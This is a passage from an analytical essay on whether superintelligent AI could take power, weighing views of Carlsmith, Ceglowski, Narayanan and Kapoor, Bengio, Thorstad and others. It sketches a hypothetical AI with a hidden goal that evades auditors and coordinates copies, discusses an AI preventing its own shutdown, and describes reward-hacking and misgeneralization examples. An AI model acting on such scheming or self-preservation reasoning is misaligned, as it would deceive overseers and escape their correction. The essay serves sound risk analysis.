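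Many writers support the argument by comparing people with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls this "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. People can also shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees could not influence how humans evolved.

### What each faculty would add to a plan

Suppose an AI system manages a company's supplies, and training has left it with a goal the owners would never accept if they knew of it. Persistence would let it advance that goal in small steps over years. With a memory that covered law, accounting and engineering, it could spot an opportunity that a human schemer would need several specialists to find. Simulation would help it predict which steps an auditor would notice, and it might invent a method that no auditor had thought to check for. If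 someone raised the alarm, a fast machine could act many times before people met to discuss it.

Copies might help a machine even more. They start with the same training, and so perhaps the same goal, whereas a human conspiracy has to recruit members, any of whom may talk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that even a system that only imitated people could surpass them by communicating quickly and running many instances in parallel. They think abilities like these could be dangerous even in an agent whose instinct for self-preservation was no stronger than an ordinary person's.

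But a plan is hard to keep secret for long, because an agent can't undo a leak the way it can fix a mistake in a program. Suppose each copy has one chance in a million of giving the plan away each day. A thousand copies would have a 69% chance of keeping the secret for a year, and ten thousand copies would have less than a 3% chance. This assumes that the copies slip independently. Identical copies might all slip in the same situations, which would help the people watching them, because a test that exposed one copy would expose the rest. But a machine that people already trusted with wide powers would have less need for secrecy.

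Chaos and slow experiments would also hinder a long plan. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded.

### Intelligence without leverage

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski argued in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, that intelligence alone does not give a machine power over the world. Stephen Hawking, he said, could not talk a cat into a carrier however much he knew about cats, and a machine confined to a server might be just as helpless with people. Weapons do not always help either. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill the emus that were damaging crops, but the birds scattered and the army gave up. Ceglowski also argues that intelligence is spread across a whole civilization, so Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries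 to start making chips.

The emus won only at first. The government later paid bounties, and hunters claimed about 57,000 in six months of 1934. People prevailed once they had a better method, and the emus could not invent a countermeasure. Servers are also less isolated than they were in 2016. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that many people now let AI answer their email and that the US military uses it widely.

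The desert island argument is harder to dismiss, because a language model has memorized much of human knowledge but still depends on people to run the power stations and chip factories. A machine that got rid of people before it could replace them would soon stop working. But this dependence protects people only until robots can do the work, and even before then a machine could gain a great deal of power by working through people, as politicians and company directors do.

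Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine might need a large lead in only one or two abilities. They point to the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other societies with fairly small advantages in technology and strategy. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. But smallpox and a civil war had already weakened the Inca empire, and Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies when he took the Aztec capital. The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the people they conquered, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not suggest that they were. The conquests are good evidence that a small group can overthrow a much larger one, but the Spaniards' advantage came from technology, disease and alliances.

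Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people get most of their power from technology. Since people can also use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with it.

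*AI is not normal technology* gives two good replies. People needed intelligence to invent the technology, and a person working with AI may not stay ahead of AI working alone. Teams of a person and a computer could once beat the best chess computers, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. The essay answers that powerful people hire intelligent ones, and that a machine could hire people too.

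Intelligence is different from power, but it can be a way of getting it. How easily a machine could use its intelligence to gain power depends on what people let it control and how well they guard the rest.

### Paid work and a guarded network

The Remote Labor Index measures one way machines turn ability into results. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation, and gave AI agents the same instructions and files. People judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent they tested succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

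That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, although the best model still failed at most of the projects. The index covers freelance work, where the client wants the work to succeed. It does not measure the ability to overcome people's resistance, which taking power from them would require.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately added weaknesses. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

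The conditions favored the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the result is strong evidence that current models can gain control of well-protected computers. It isn't evidence about their goals, because AISI had told them to break in.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to calling such systems superhuman. She argues that a machine without consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence does not become more than human by solving problems faster. She also objects to defining intelligence as the ability to do economically valuable work, which is all that the Remote Labor Index measures. She is right that "superhuman" leaves out much of what people value in one another. But a machine needs none of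 these qualities to break into a network, and a lack of empathy, if anything, makes a powerful machine more worrying.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at two tasks that matter a great deal for power: forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, and persuading people to act against their own interests. In a passage about forecasting that the blog Noahpinion quotes, they argue that chance plays such a large part in some events that people already predict them nearly as well as anyone could.

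The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes the idea of a ceiling precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

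Only the last term depends on the forecaster. The term before it is the irreducible error. If the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages an error of 0.21, and someone who says 60% averages 0.22.

Such a small difference can still be valuable. If everyone else thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening, someone who knows the chance is 70% can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it happens, and gain 10 cents on average. The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. An election is less uncertain to someone who has seen private polls, and a machine that read every local newspaper might face less uncertainty than a team of people.

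*AI is not normal technology* cites results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares language models with people at forecasting real events. The models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's trend line projects that they will catch up in mid-2027. These results do not yet test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which will look right if models level off near the superforecasters. If models move well past them, the ceiling applied only to humans.

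Machines are further ahead in persuasion. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. That same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that training a model to persuade could make it much more persuasive. The most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

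People lose nothing by changing their opinion in an experiment, so neither study tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. A third study, from 2025, comes closer. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a chat partner tried to influence them. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude was better than the human persuaders at steering people toward both right and wrong answers, and the wrong answers cost them money. The sums were small, the human persuaders were not professionals, and the people taking the quiz did not know which advice was bad. Getting someone to knowingly give up their savings or betray their employer would be much harder. But the claim that people are already close to the limit of what is possible looks weaker for persuasion than for forecasting.

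### Whether capability brings goals

According to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. If that is true, a superintelligence would not automatically be kind or hostile, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain where harmful goals would come from.

Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that has to keep a factory running cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it is not hostile to people. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to stop the people cleaning it. He limits the claim to agents that plan in suitable ways, since an agent that cared only about finishing a report today would gain little from power next year.

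Ceglowski doubts that intelligent machines would pursue simple goals relentlessly, because he thinks complex minds probably have complex motives. As an example, he recalls that the most brilliant person he ever met, a former roommate, spent his days playing *World of Warcraft*. But companies have little reason to sell a brilliant machine that does nothing. They train agents to finish tasks, and a system that gives up easily will lose customers to one that does not.

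Training can also produce a goal that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went in circles hitting the same targets, and scored more than human players usually did. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the system learns to pursue something else that happened to earn the reward during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

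These errors were harmless because the programs could only play games. Bengio and colleagues worry about similar errors in systems that can act in the world. They also accept that a system can be capable without pursuing goals, and they propose building one, called "Scientist AI", that would explain observations and estimate probabilities. It could also check an agent's proposed actions and block those too likely to do harm.

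If this worked, a machine could have superhuman memory and simulation abilities without having any goals. But people could undo much of the benefit by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. They would have a commercial reason to do so, since customers often want work done rather than explained.

The second step is plausible, but it does not necessarily follow from the first. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the reviewer agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone but wishes the pair had done much more to defend their later assumptions.

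### Time to notice and correct

If harmful goals appear gradually in machines of modest power, people can find and fix them. People would have much less time to do this in an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for such an explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth.

In Bostrom's version, intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. In his example, people supply a constant effort, the machine adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, and progress gets easier as *I* rises. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in about 18 months, and soon afterward becomes infinite. The table changes only the difficulty, keeping the same effort and starting speed. The constant *k* is about 0.0385 a month, and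 *I* starts at 1.

| Difficulty as intelligence rises | Rate of improvement | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* (Bostrom's example) | *kI*(1 + *I*) | 18 months |
| Stays the same | *k*(1 + *I*) | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | *k*(1 + *I*)/*I* | 2,100 years |

Thorstad thinks discoveries usually get harder to make, because researchers make the easy ones first. He cites drug research, where a billion dollars produced more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals only by hiring far more researchers, as research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Fast growth also often levels off. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

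In 2022 Thorstad also challenged believers in an explosion to name a plausible measure of performance that had been growing exponentially. METR's time horizons are now such a measure, and at their recent pace they would grow a thousandfold in three years. But developers have been spending far more on computing and research, so the trend may not last, and it does not show that progress is getting easier.

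Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but a catastrophe would not require one. Carlsmith deliberately puts less weight on very rapid growth than some earlier writers did. Even three years is a short time for a government, since the European Union took longer than that to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will determine how fast society changes. A hospital or a court may take years to adopt a new system, which gives people time to notice its faults. Kapoor also argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that capable systems gain power in the real world only if people and institutions choose to give it to them. He and his colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on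 tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

Slow adoption limits what people let machines do. It protects less against a machine that acts without permission, because such a machine can attack people and institutions that have not adopted it. Institutions that are slow to adopt technology can also be slow to repair their software or change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so companies have a commercial reason to control it. *AI is not normal technology* answers that companies in a race may accept those errors to stay ahead. Companies have both incentives, and which is stronger probably depends on who pays for the damage.

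Kapoor and colleagues think delay is not enough and want institutions to change too. They call resilience the most neglected defense against the risks of AI. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records for a week will lose fewer patients when an attack disables its computers, whether the attacker is a person or a machine.
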